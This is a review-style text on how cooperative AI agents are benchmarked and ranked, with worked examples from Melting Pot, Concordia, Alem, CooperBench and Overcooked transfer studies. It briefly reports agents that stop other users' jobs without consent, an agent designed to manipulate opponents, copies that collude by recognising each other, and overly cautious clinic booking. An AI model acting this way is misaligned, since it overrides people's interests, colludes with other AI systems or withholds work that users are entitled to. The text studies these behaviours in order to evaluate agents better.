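Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇

pᵢ ~ Beta(Λᵢν, (1 − Λᵢ)ν)

δᵢⱼ is 1 if test item i has demand j and 0 if it doesn't. If the demand is present, the first line gives θⱼ, the entry's ability to meet it. If it's absent, the line gives ρ, which the paper calls the base chance. The second line multiplies the seven results to get the expected score Λᵢ, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. In the third line, the observed score pᵢ varies around Λᵢ, and it varies less when ν is large.

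The paper's estimates for two entries show how this works. Team 1's entry has the highest total in the contest report. The last two rows give the results of applying the second equation to the estimates.

| | Team 1 (entry 3) | Team 5 (entry 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Following conventions | 0.570 | 0.693 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.590 |
| Expected score with none of the seven demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
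| Expected score with both of these demands | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Team 1's expected score is 0.837⁷ = 0.29 in a scenario with no prosocial demands and 0.837⁵ × 0.570 × 0.416 = 0.10 in one that requires conventions and reciprocity. Team 1 is ahead in the first kind of scenario, and Team 5 is ahead in the second.

Across the contest, high-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that demanded none of the seven abilities. Several entries that used learning showed the same pattern as the hand-written winner. Tešić and colleagues think the leaders plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability.

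#### How far to trust the estimates

The paper also reports that some low scorers had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions than some high scorers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates mostly measure how far an entry's score falls when a demand appears. Suppose an entry scores 0.15 in every scenario. The model would give it a base chance of about 0.76 and the same value for every ability, because 0.76⁷ is about 0.15. Team 1's reciprocity is only 0.42, but its expected score when reciprocity is the only demand is 0.14, almost the same as this uniformly poor entry's. To compare two entries on an ability, a tester should use their expected scores in the scenarios that demand it.

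The labels are another weakness. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios, so nobody can tell from these data which of the three caused an entry's difficulties. Teaching and sanctioning also coincided. Some demands appeared in very few scenarios, which makes their estimates imprecise. For Team 1's entry, the 94% interval for teaching ability runs from 0.61 to 0.93.

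The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly. Tešić and colleagues drew conclusions only about entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation in the test data. They split the data by blocks of episodes instead of by scenario, so blocks from the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data. Accurate predictions are therefore limited evidence about how an entry would do in a new scenario.

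The analysis doesn't allow for differences between substrates either. If a demand occurs mostly in one game, a low estimate may just mean that the entry is bad at that game. Future organisers could reduce this problem by including each demand in several games.

Black-box prediction programs were often slightly more accurate than measurement layouts. But they don't estimate abilities, so they are more useful for predicting a score than for explaining it.

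### One table with different winners

Even with perfectly measured scores, the winner can depend on how a tester combines them. In this invented example, two agents play four games, and 1.0 is the best baseline's score in each:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Here are the results under several rules:

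| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.95 | A |
| Worst game | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| Games won | 1 | 3 | B |
| Elo rating, relative to the average | −95 | +95 | B |
| Nash averaging, scores as given | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Nash averaging, each game rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

#### Mean and worst game

Under the contest's rule, A would have beaten the best baseline, although it did worse than that baseline in three of the four games. The mean is the right choice if the games are equally important and a point on the normalised scale is worth the same in each. It is a bad choice if A's 2.4 in game 1 is high only because the baselines' scores there were close together.

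The worst-game score is useful when any failure would do serious harm, as it would for an assistant that negotiates on behalf of the public. However, one badly designed game can decide the score. Adding games can only lower it or leave it unchanged, which makes scores from suites of different sizes hard to compare.

The mean is also sensitive to near-duplicate games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three tasks, in which agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84. Adding a slight variation of the third task changes their averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. A similar problem can arise in a contest with nine scenarios for Clean Up and three for Allelopathic Harvest, unless the organisers average the scenarios within each substrate first.

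#### Elo ratings

Elo is a rating system from chess. It predicts that player i will beat player j with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Here r is a player's rating. If the tester counts each game as a match, B beats A 75% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(3) = 191 points. The size of each win doesn't matter, so A's 2.4 counts the same as 1.01 would. Smith and colleagues report that the Concordia contest used Elo ratings to choose five finalists, which then played each other.

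Elo assumes that a single number can describe an agent's skill. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can have the same rating, and Elo then wrongly predicts that every match is even. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle like this in which each favourite wins 90% of the time. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating from 0 to −63 and raises B's to 63, although neither agent plays any differently. Contest teams that submit several similar entries could distort a ranking in the same way.

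#### Games as voters

Another approach treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compare several election rules for combining these rankings. Scores from different games don't need a common scale, because only the agents' order within each game counts.

An agent that beats each of the others in more games than it loses is called the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule, which essentially counts how many rivals an agent beats in this way, always ranks a Condorcet winner first. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in each game, doesn't always do so. In the paper's example of an invented pentathlon, agent C beats both rivals in most events, but Elo and the Borda count tie it with agent A. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) proposes a rating method that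 avoids this problem.

A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose three games rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. A rule called maximal lotteries assigns each agent a probability instead of picking a single winner, and here each gets one third. From this the tester can see that the data contain a cycle, which an ordinary ranking would hide.

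A tester might want a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner and also guarantees that if two halves of the suite have the same winner, so does the whole suite. Lanctot and colleagues point out that no rule can do both without using probabilities, as maximal lotteries do.

Voting rules also exaggerate small differences. B's win in game 4, by 0.8 to 0.7, counts as much as A's win in game 1. If the error in each score is about 0.1, game 4 should count as a tie.

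#### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to prevent duplicate games from changing a ranking. It uses an imaginary zero-sum game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and the other picks a task to make that score low. Each agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the players' choices most evenly.

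In the invented example, the first player picks B and the second picks game 4, where B does worst. The ratings are then the scores in game 4, and the other three games have no effect.

Suppose the tester first rescales each game so that the better agent gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. A then has scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and B has 0, 1, 1 and 1. The equilibrium puts half the weight on game 1 and one sixth on each of the others, so A and B tie. The three games that B wins now look like copies, and Nash averaging gives a set of copies the weight of a single game. This is the right result if they are duplicates, but two agents can rank the same way in games that test very different skills.

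Lanctot and colleagues found the same loss of data in practice. Nash averaging used only four of 54 Atari video games to rank eight agents. When they added a human and a random player, it again used four games, but only one of them was from the original four.

Nash averaging's designers also acknowledge that users lose control over the weights. But the method can show that a suite favours current agents. In the designers' Atari test, human players tied for first under Nash averaging, and the designers suggest that the suite had too few games requiring specifically human skills.

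#### Which rule works best?

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested how quickly different rules reach the correct ranking as scores come in. They used simulated tasks and results from 57 Atari games. In this table, each figure is the average share of agent pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds:

| Rule | Simulated tasks, similar rankings | Atari |
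|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo, recalculated from all results | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization, recalculated from all results | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Nash averaging | 8.8% | 10.6% |

The Nash averaging results come from two different versions of the method. Elo did well on both sets of tasks, despite its theoretical faults.

The mean's poor result on Atari needs careful interpretation because the test's definition of the correct ranking suits rules based on wins. Nobody knows the true ranking of Atari agents, so the researchers defined it as the ranking that disagrees least with the orders in the individual games. A tester who cares how many points an agent gets could reasonably prefer the mean, and would have a different idea of the correct ranking.

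The 2023 paper includes a test that does not require such a definition. The researchers ranked human players using about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in 3,000 other games. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. Copeland's rule made significantly smaller errors than Elo, while the Borda count made significantly larger ones. The result supports using some voting rules to predict who will win at Diplomacy, but it doesn't show that the winners were better at cooperating.

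### Adding the partners' returns

All of these rules start from the tested agents' scores, so none would have revealed the dead bot in Territory. The bots' returns, which Leibo and colleagues had suggested as a secondary measure, would have shown it.

Suppose the tester records these returns for the two invented agents. This time, 1.0 is what the partners get when a well-behaved reference agent replaces the tested agents.

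| Partners' average return | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| With B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A's higher mean comes from game 1, where its partners lose most of their return. A tester who wants a cooperative agent therefore has a strong reason to prefer B.

Adding everyone's returns together could hide the problem again. Suppose game 1 has two tested agents and one partner, and a unit is worth the same number of points to each of them. The total is 2 × 2.4 + 0.2 = 5.0 with A and 2 × 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 with B. A scores higher because the two agents together gain more than the partner loses. The partners' returns therefore need their own column in the results.

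Setting a minimum is safer than using a weighted average for the same reason. If the tester requires the partners to score at least 0.8 in every scenario, A fails in game 1 no matter how high its own score is.

An agent can behave well and still leave its partner with a low return. A bot that always defects, for example, gets a higher return from an agent that lets itself be exploited than from one that defends itself. The tester should decide before the test which partners an agent ought to benefit, and apply the minimum only in scenarios with those partners.

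### A checklist for scoring

1. Before announcing the rule, ask someone to write an agent that gets a high score without cooperating. Change the rule or the scenarios if they succeed.
2. Don't give entrants feedback from any scenario that counts in the final.
3. Include scenarios with only one focal agent, and some that mix agents from different teams.
4. Average the scenarios within each game before averaging across games, and group near-duplicate games together.
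5. Check whether a small gap between baselines is inflating any normalised score. Publish the raw scores too.
6. Choose the combining rule in advance to suit the agent's intended use, then show the ranking under at least one other rule.
7. Report each agent's score in every game, with its margin of error, and point out the worst one.
8. Report partners' returns separately, compared with what they get alongside a reference agent, and set a minimum where the agent ought to benefit them.
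9. If the report will claim specific abilities, label the demands before seeing any scores, and make sure each demand appears in several games and not always with the same other demands.
10. Watch recordings of the highest-scoring episodes as well as the failures.

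## Testing language-model agents in new situations with new partners

Teams in the 2023 Melting Pot contest had to submit separate agents for each of its four games. In a follow-up contest in 2024, each team had to submit one agent that could play every game. The 2024 contest used Concordia, in which players read about their situation and write what they want to do. An agent built on a language model can switch from a game set in a fruit market to one set in a strike meeting without retraining, so a tester can vary both the game and the partners while keeping the agent the same.

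### How the Concordia contest worked

A program called the game master runs each simulation, much as a host runs a tabletop role-playing game:

1. It tells each player what they can see and hear.
2. Each player writes an action or a remark, in any words they like.
3. The game master decides what happens as a result and tells the players.
4. It turns the outcome into a score for each player.

Language models do part of the game master's work, including some of the scoring, so their mistakes can affect the results.

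Smith and colleagues built the contest from five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation | Source of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub | They want to meet but prefer different pubs, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants negotiate over fruit | Each wants a better price, but both lose a profitable deal if neither gives way |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike | A strike needs enough workers, and those who stay at work earn wages |
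| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | The elders also have to satisfy their own villagers |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Players can break the promises they have just made |

The contest kept Melting Pot's resident and visitor modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent make up the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders join. Visitor mode tests whether the agent can fit in with how other players do things.

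Every entry used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, or scaffolding, which controls what information the agent stores, what prompts it sends to the model and how it uses the responses. One team's code had the model rate the possible loss from each action from 0 to 10, then chose the action with the lowest expected loss. The organisers also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step. These rules stopped richer teams from buying an advantage, but as a result the contest compared scaffolding rather than models.

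In the development phase, from mid-September to mid-November 2024, teams could test an agent once a day on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final entries from 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios, with background players the teams had not encountered.

### One negotiation in detail

In one Haggling game, an entry played Maeve, who was selling slightly bruised apples to Linnea. Maeve said she had paid two coins for each apple, and she offered them at one and a half. Linnea wanted to pay one coin, so Maeve came down to one and a quarter. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the negotiation, and its summary included praise for Maeve's flexibility and cooperative intent.

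Whether Maeve negotiated well depends on what the apples really cost her. Suppose that Linnea accepts the last offer and can resell each apple for three coins:

| Maeve's real cost | Maeve's gain per apple | Linnea's gain per apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coins, as she said | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 coin, so she was bluffing | 0.25 | 1.75 |

If Maeve told the truth, she sold at a loss, although any price between two and three coins would have benefited both merchants. If she was bluffing, both gained. The conversation is equally friendly either way, so a tester needs to check each player's gain against their private costs.

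### The contest results

The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 was the best. The average entry scored 0.426. This number isn't comparable with scores from the Melting Pot contest, where 1.0 meant matching the best baseline. Even a perfect agent might not have scored 1, since some held-out scenarios included partners who were not inclined to cooperate.

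Results varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average was close to 0.9. Only five entries did clearly better than the rational agent baseline, which ranked 16th out of 26 by Elo rating. The top entry's rating was 111 points above the baseline's, which corresponds to winning about 65% of matches against it.

The organisers labelled the abilities that each scenario required before the contest began. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where agents needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best entries seemed to differ from the baseline mainly in persuasion, according to a measurement layout, the kind of model that Tešić and colleagues applied to Melting Pot.

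These labels are hard to separate from the substrates. According to the organisers' descriptions, only Reality Show required agents to follow conventions, and only Pub Coordination had the coordination label. A low score for following conventions may therefore reflect something else that made Reality Show difficult. The evidence on persuasion is a little better because four of the five substrates required it.

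In the final, the five best entries and the baseline rational agent played each other. The entry rated highest in the previous round came last by Elo, below the baseline, and the entry previously rated fourth won. Other ranking rules put the former leader fourth out of six, still a large fall. The agents were the same as before, so the most likely cause is the change of partners, though small differences in Elo can also be noise.

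The contest ranked agents by their own returns, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that agents could exploit irrational players. One team described its strategy as adversarial, because the agent tried to manipulate its opponents' reasoning. Another team programmed its agent to detect its own copies and cooperate with them, much as the winning team in the Melting Pot contest had done, but this agent came only 20th.

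### How new were the held-out scenarios?

The held-out scenarios used the same five substrates and changed only the time, place and number of players, so a team could reuse good haggling code in a market set in a different town. The contest therefore gives reasonable evidence of how agents handle new partners in familiar kinds of situation, but weak evidence of how they handle unfamiliar kinds.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues think this may be because teams had overfitted their agents to details of those scenarios. But the partners had also changed, and some of the new ones were less cooperative. Running the public scenarios with the held-out partners, and the held-out scenarios with the public partners, would show which change mattered more. To test agents in a new kind of situation, the organisers could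 have kept one whole substrate secret, such as the strike, and let teams practise on the other four.

The small model, Gemma 2, is another problem. It sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and teams often saw their agents' actions contradict what the agents had said. Smith and colleagues warn that such failures limit what the contest can show about cooperation. Gemma 2 is also far behind current models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

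### Alem: generating the need to coordinate

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a test based on the survival game Craftax. A warrior, a forager and a miner explore, trade, make tools and fight monsters together. Like many games, Alem generates a new map each time, but it also generates new requirements for teamwork. A rock that two players have to strike at the same moment in one episode may need all three in the next, or may need one player to start the job and another to finish it soon afterwards.

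A single number, α, controls the difficulty. Specialists always succeed at their own kind of task, while other players succeed with probability 1 − α. On the hard setting, α is 0.9, so a forager who tries the miner's work succeeds 10% of the time. A higher α also leaves less time for handovers and makes more tasks require the whole team.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models in teams of three copies, without training them on the game. They scored ordinary progress and coordinated tasks separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. These are some results on the hard setting:

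| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordinated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 did twice as well as the much smaller Gemma model on ordinary tasks but less than half as well on coordinated ones. A single combined score would not have shown this difference. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, and the experiment didn't include any Anthropic models, so today's best models may score considerably higher.

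The human result comes from one two-hour session, in which the researchers completed only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. They would probably have scored higher with more time, but they also knew the game unusually well, so their score isn't a good estimate of how ordinary players would do.

Coordination depended heavily on communication. Without the message channel, Gemini's score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% on coordinated tasks, but only from 13.8% to 11.6% on ordinary tasks. This difference is better evidence that messages help agents work together than a drop in the total score would be.

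#### Mixed teams

The main results are for models working with copies of themselves. Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams of three, comparing each team's score with the average its members got when working with their own copies. All six did worse on coordinated tasks, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did slightly better on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their conventions and plans.

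A mixed team could score below the average for teams of copies even if the models' conventions don't clash. Suppose that three models do their part of a three-player task correctly 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Teams of copies then succeed with probabilities 0.9³ = 0.729, 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.3³ = 0.027, which average 0.324. A mixed team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162, half as often, because one weak player can make the whole team fail. Combining models of similar ability would be a better test of whether their conventions clash.

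Roles matter here, as they do in Overcooked. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordinated tasks with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% with the roles rotated so that Gemini was the miner.

Alem generates a huge number of situations, all within one survival game in which the players mostly want the same things. It is a good test of whether agents can work out who has to do what, and when, but it provides little evidence of whether they can resolve conflicts of interest, such as a dispute over wages.

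### CooperBench: sharing a codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can work on the same code at the same time, as programmers often have to. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source code repositories. In each task, the agents have to add different features to the same program. They work on separate virtual machines and can send each other messages. The test software then merges their changes and checks whether both features work.

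The two features are always compatible, but they usually require changes to overlapping code. In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. Their text edits didn't conflict, but the resulting program didn't work.

GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks when one agent built both features, but only 28% when two copies built one each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47% and 26%. Letting agents send messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly increase the success rate. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

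In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, which shows that the work can be split. Agents solved 3 out of 10. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair, so coding difficulty can't fully explain those failures.

The benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published newer results in May, using GPT-5.5:

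| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% |
| Two agents with shared version control | 51% |
| A lead and a team member, with a shared task list and notes | 61% |

Version control is software that lets programmers exchange and combine their changes. The CooperBench documentation describes it as optional, so the smaller gap between one agent and two may come from the tools as well as the newer model. The gap is about 4.5 points before rounding. If the tasks were independent, its standard error would be about 2.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

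Shared version control also created a new kind of failure. In 32% of pairs, the agents copied each other's work until both had the same version of the code, losing one of the features.

The third set-up did better than one agent, but much of the cooperation happens in the lead agent, which spends about two minutes combining the features after its teammate has finished. Although a company choosing software for its programmers may not care about this, it matters to a tester who wants to know how well a model cooperates, because removing the shared notes lowered the pass rate from 31 out of 50 tasks to 15 out of 46.

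The situations also vary less than the number of tasks suggests. Khatua and colleagues wrote 34 pools of features and made a task from every possible pair within a pool. A pool of 12 features therefore gives 66 tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark, all from the same state of one program. The partners vary even less. The benchmark can pair different models, but these results all come from agents running on the same model.

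### Agents that serve different people

Both agents in CooperBench want the merged program to work. Agents in everyday use will often represent people who want different things. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in 77 scenarios across four settings. They compared a coordinator, meaning one agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with agents that could send each other messages:

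| Setting | What the users share | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Merge queue | Limited time to test code before a release | Value of merged work, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

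In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. Coordinators fulfilled the request about twice as often as teams did.

A coordinator has an easier job in one respect, because it sees every request and has nobody to negotiate with. The gap therefore reflects information lost between agents as well as poor cooperation. In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request. But when it placed the order, the request was in its context (the text the model can take into account) in only 47% to 67% of cases.

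Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a rule that agents couldn't place an order until they had read their messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran the episodes without any changes. The benefit of the rule is therefore closer to 28 points than to 73, and a tester who leaves out the unchanged rerun will greatly overestimate it.

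Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Clearer instructions helped much more. When the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 team's score rose to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This suggests that much of the original failure came from overly cautious booking rather than an inability to cooperate. It doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator, because the coordinator hadn't received these instructions.

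Group scores can also reward uncooperative behavior. In the API key setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so a tester who records only the score can mistake interference for good teamwork.

In larger teams, many agents did nothing, a different problem that a test with only two agents could not have found. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

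Tests like these take a lot of computing. Running 74 of the scenarios once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Adding mixed teams and repeated runs would multiply that total, which may be why each team consisted of copies of one model.

### When the model has read about the game

A situation that is new to an agent's designers may already be covered in the training data of its language model. A model's choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, may reflect descriptions of the game in that data more than the payoffs it is given.

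*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by changing the wording step by step. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models always or almost always cooperated, even after the experimenters replaced the story with a neutral one and rescaled the payoffs. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two inconsistently. A tester who used only the usual names would have concluded that the larger models cooperate reliably.

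This is consistent with the results of Tewolde and colleagues, who found that models always defected in one-off dilemmas. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) points out that Tewolde and colleagues had removed suggestive wording from their experiments. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also found that cooperation varied with how the same payoffs were described.

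Success in a famous game can also be misleading. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat. But they were worse than people at adapting when the environment changed.

#### Changing the payoffs

Renaming the actions shows whether a model depends on particular words. Changing the payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong shows whether it uses the numbers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with several classic games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject very low offers. In the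 changed version, the second player gets 40 points for rejecting.

An offer of 10 reveals little, because a model might reject it to get 40 points or because people usually reject such offers. An offer of 45 is also uninformative, since accepting it is normal and earns more points than rejecting it. An offer of 37 is much more useful, because most people would accept it in the ordinary game, but here rejecting it earns three more points. The experimenters therefore give every model the same set of offers from 10 to 50, instead of relying on another copy of the model to make an informative one.

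#### What generated and private scenarios can do

The Concordia contest partly had this problem because its Reality Show scenario includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, three of the best-known games in the field. Haggling is harder to answer from memory because the right price depends on the merchants' costs. But the organisers have published all the scenarios, so newer models may have seen even Haggling in training.

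Generated scenarios help because no model can have memorised a particular map or set of prices that didn't exist before the test. To check how far knowledge of Craftax could take a model, Alem's designers gave Gemma 4 31B the full Craftax rules but left out Alem's coordination rules and cues. It scored only 0.7% on coordinated tasks, compared with 8.8% when it had those rules and cues. This is good evidence that knowing Craftax isn't enough for coordination, though it may still help with ordinary tasks such as making tools. However, a generator varies only what its designers programmed it to vary, so a model can become familiar with the type of problem without having seen the exact one.

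Khatua and colleagues instead wrote new features by hand. They chose repositories that two popular coding benchmarks don't use and hid the tests and solutions from the agents. But the repositories are public and popular, so a model may already have learned much of their code in training. The project has also published full recordings of agents attempting the tasks, and developers could include these in future training data, deliberately or not.

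Keeping scenarios private solves this problem for longer. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their human-like Hanabi partners on a server and give each entrant a single run, and a tester could do the same with whole situations. But outsiders then can't check the scenarios for mistakes, such as a negotiation in which no deal benefits both sides. As a compromise, testers could let independent reviewers inspect the scenarios in confidence, then publish each set after its final use and write a new one.

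Prior knowledge can be useful, since a negotiating assistant should know how people usually haggle. It becomes a problem when a tester presents a familiar game as a new one. To check whether an agent is relying on prior knowledge, a tester can run each situation with its usual names, then with neutral names, and then with payoffs that make a different action best. An agent that responds to the payoffs should change its behaviour only in the last version.

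## Whether training on one game or many produces transfer

A language model can enter an unfamiliar negotiation without special training, but a developer who wants it to cooperate better usually has to train it. Practice in one game may also improve an agent's cooperation in others, which researchers call transfer. Testers need to know how far transfer extends, because if it extends only to slightly different versions of the same game, a high score in Hanabi or Overcooked is weak evidence of how the agent will do elsewhere.

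### How to test for transfer

A transfer test compares copies of one base agent, meaning the agent as it was before the training that the tester wants to study:

1. Measure the base agent in target games that play no part in the training.
2. Train one copy on the source game, then measure it in the target games, both with its own copies and with new partners.
3. Train another copy for just as long on something that needs similar general skills but no cooperation, such as a one-player puzzle.
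4. Train a third copy directly on the target games, to see how much improvement was possible.

The tester can then calculate what share of the possible improvement came from training on the source game:

share = (T − B)/(D − B)

B is the base agent's score in the target games, T is its score after training on the source game, and D is its score after training directly on the target games. Suppose a base agent scores 20 in a warehouse game, 35 after training on Hanabi and 80 after training in the warehouse game. The share, (T − B)/(D − B), is 15/60, or 25%. But if a copy of the agent trained on one-player puzzles instead scores 30, cooperative training accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, and the share falls to about 8%.

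The tester should also check whether the agent can do the basic task in the target game. An agent that can't find the onions in a new kitchen will fail with every partner, so its score doesn't measure how well it coordinates.

Whether training transfers also depends on how much the new task differs from the training task. A cook who moves to a kitchen with the pots on the other side faces a new layout with the same actions and goal, while a cook who has to help put up a tent faces a new game. Nearly all the direct evidence from trained agents concerns new layouts.

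### Many kitchens with one partner

Most Overcooked researchers have tried to prepare agents to work with unfamiliar partners by training them with many partners in one kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents in a huge number of kitchens, but only with copies of themselves. They call this method cross-environment cooperation (CEC).

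Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) was first tested in a small grid game in which two agents earn points while standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so the agents need a way to decide who goes where. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as "red goes up and blue goes down". The CEC agents trained with the squares and starting positions shuffled each time and never saw the fixed version. When paired with partners from other training runs, they scored 0.931 in that version, where perfect play scores 0.955. They did better than agents that had trained on that exact layout, whether by self-play or with many partners.

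The researchers then added two pink squares, so that a pair could earn points on either colour:

| Layout | Self-play | Many partners, one layout | CEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed layout | 0.083 | 0.251 | 0.404 |
| New layouts | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.446 |

CEC was still the best method, but its score on the fixed layout was less than half its score with one colour. When there are more ways to succeed, partners that haven't trained together are more likely to choose different ones, and training on varied layouts didn't reliably teach the agents to choose the same one.

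#### The Overcooked experiment

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates Overcooked kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places pots, onions, plates and serving areas where the cooks can reach them, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens.

Each CEC agent trained for 3 billion steps. The comparison agents trained for just as long in one standard kitchen, each using ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of partners saved at different stages of their training. In E3T, the partner makes some random moves and the agent learns to predict what its partner will do.

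In cross-play on the five standard kitchen layouts, CEC agents averaged 130.5 points, more than agents trained by any of the comparison methods, even though only the comparison agents had practised on those layouts. On 100 other generated layouts, the agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored 0. They probably couldn't cook there at all, so their scores aren't evidence about cooperation.

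On the standard layouts, training elsewhere beat training directly on the target, so the share of transfer by the formula above was over 100%. That figure depends on how good the direct training was. According to *OvercookedV2*, agents in the original game fail with strangers largely because they haven't practised in the situations that strangers create, and adding such situations to their training helps. Varied kitchens also give an agent practice in a wider range of situations, so CEC's advantage may come partly from this practice and not only from the general norms of cooperation that Jha and colleagues think their agents learned.

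Another possibility was that separate CEC runs happened to share a habit, such as always walking clockwise, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. They used the scores to model a population in which agents gradually switch to whichever method scores best with the other agents. The population moved towards CEC or a fine-tuned version of it, which is some evidence against a shared habit as the main explanation.

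Fine-tuning the agent for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen improved its cross-play scores there but made it worse in the 100 generated kitchens. A developer who specialises a general agent for one customer should therefore repeat the transfer test afterwards.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC agents scored higher than agents trained by fictitious co-play but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless preferred the CEC agents to the E3T agents and collided with them less often. The researchers noticed that CEC agents were good at getting out of the way, even when this lowered the team's score.

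### Less familiar kitchens

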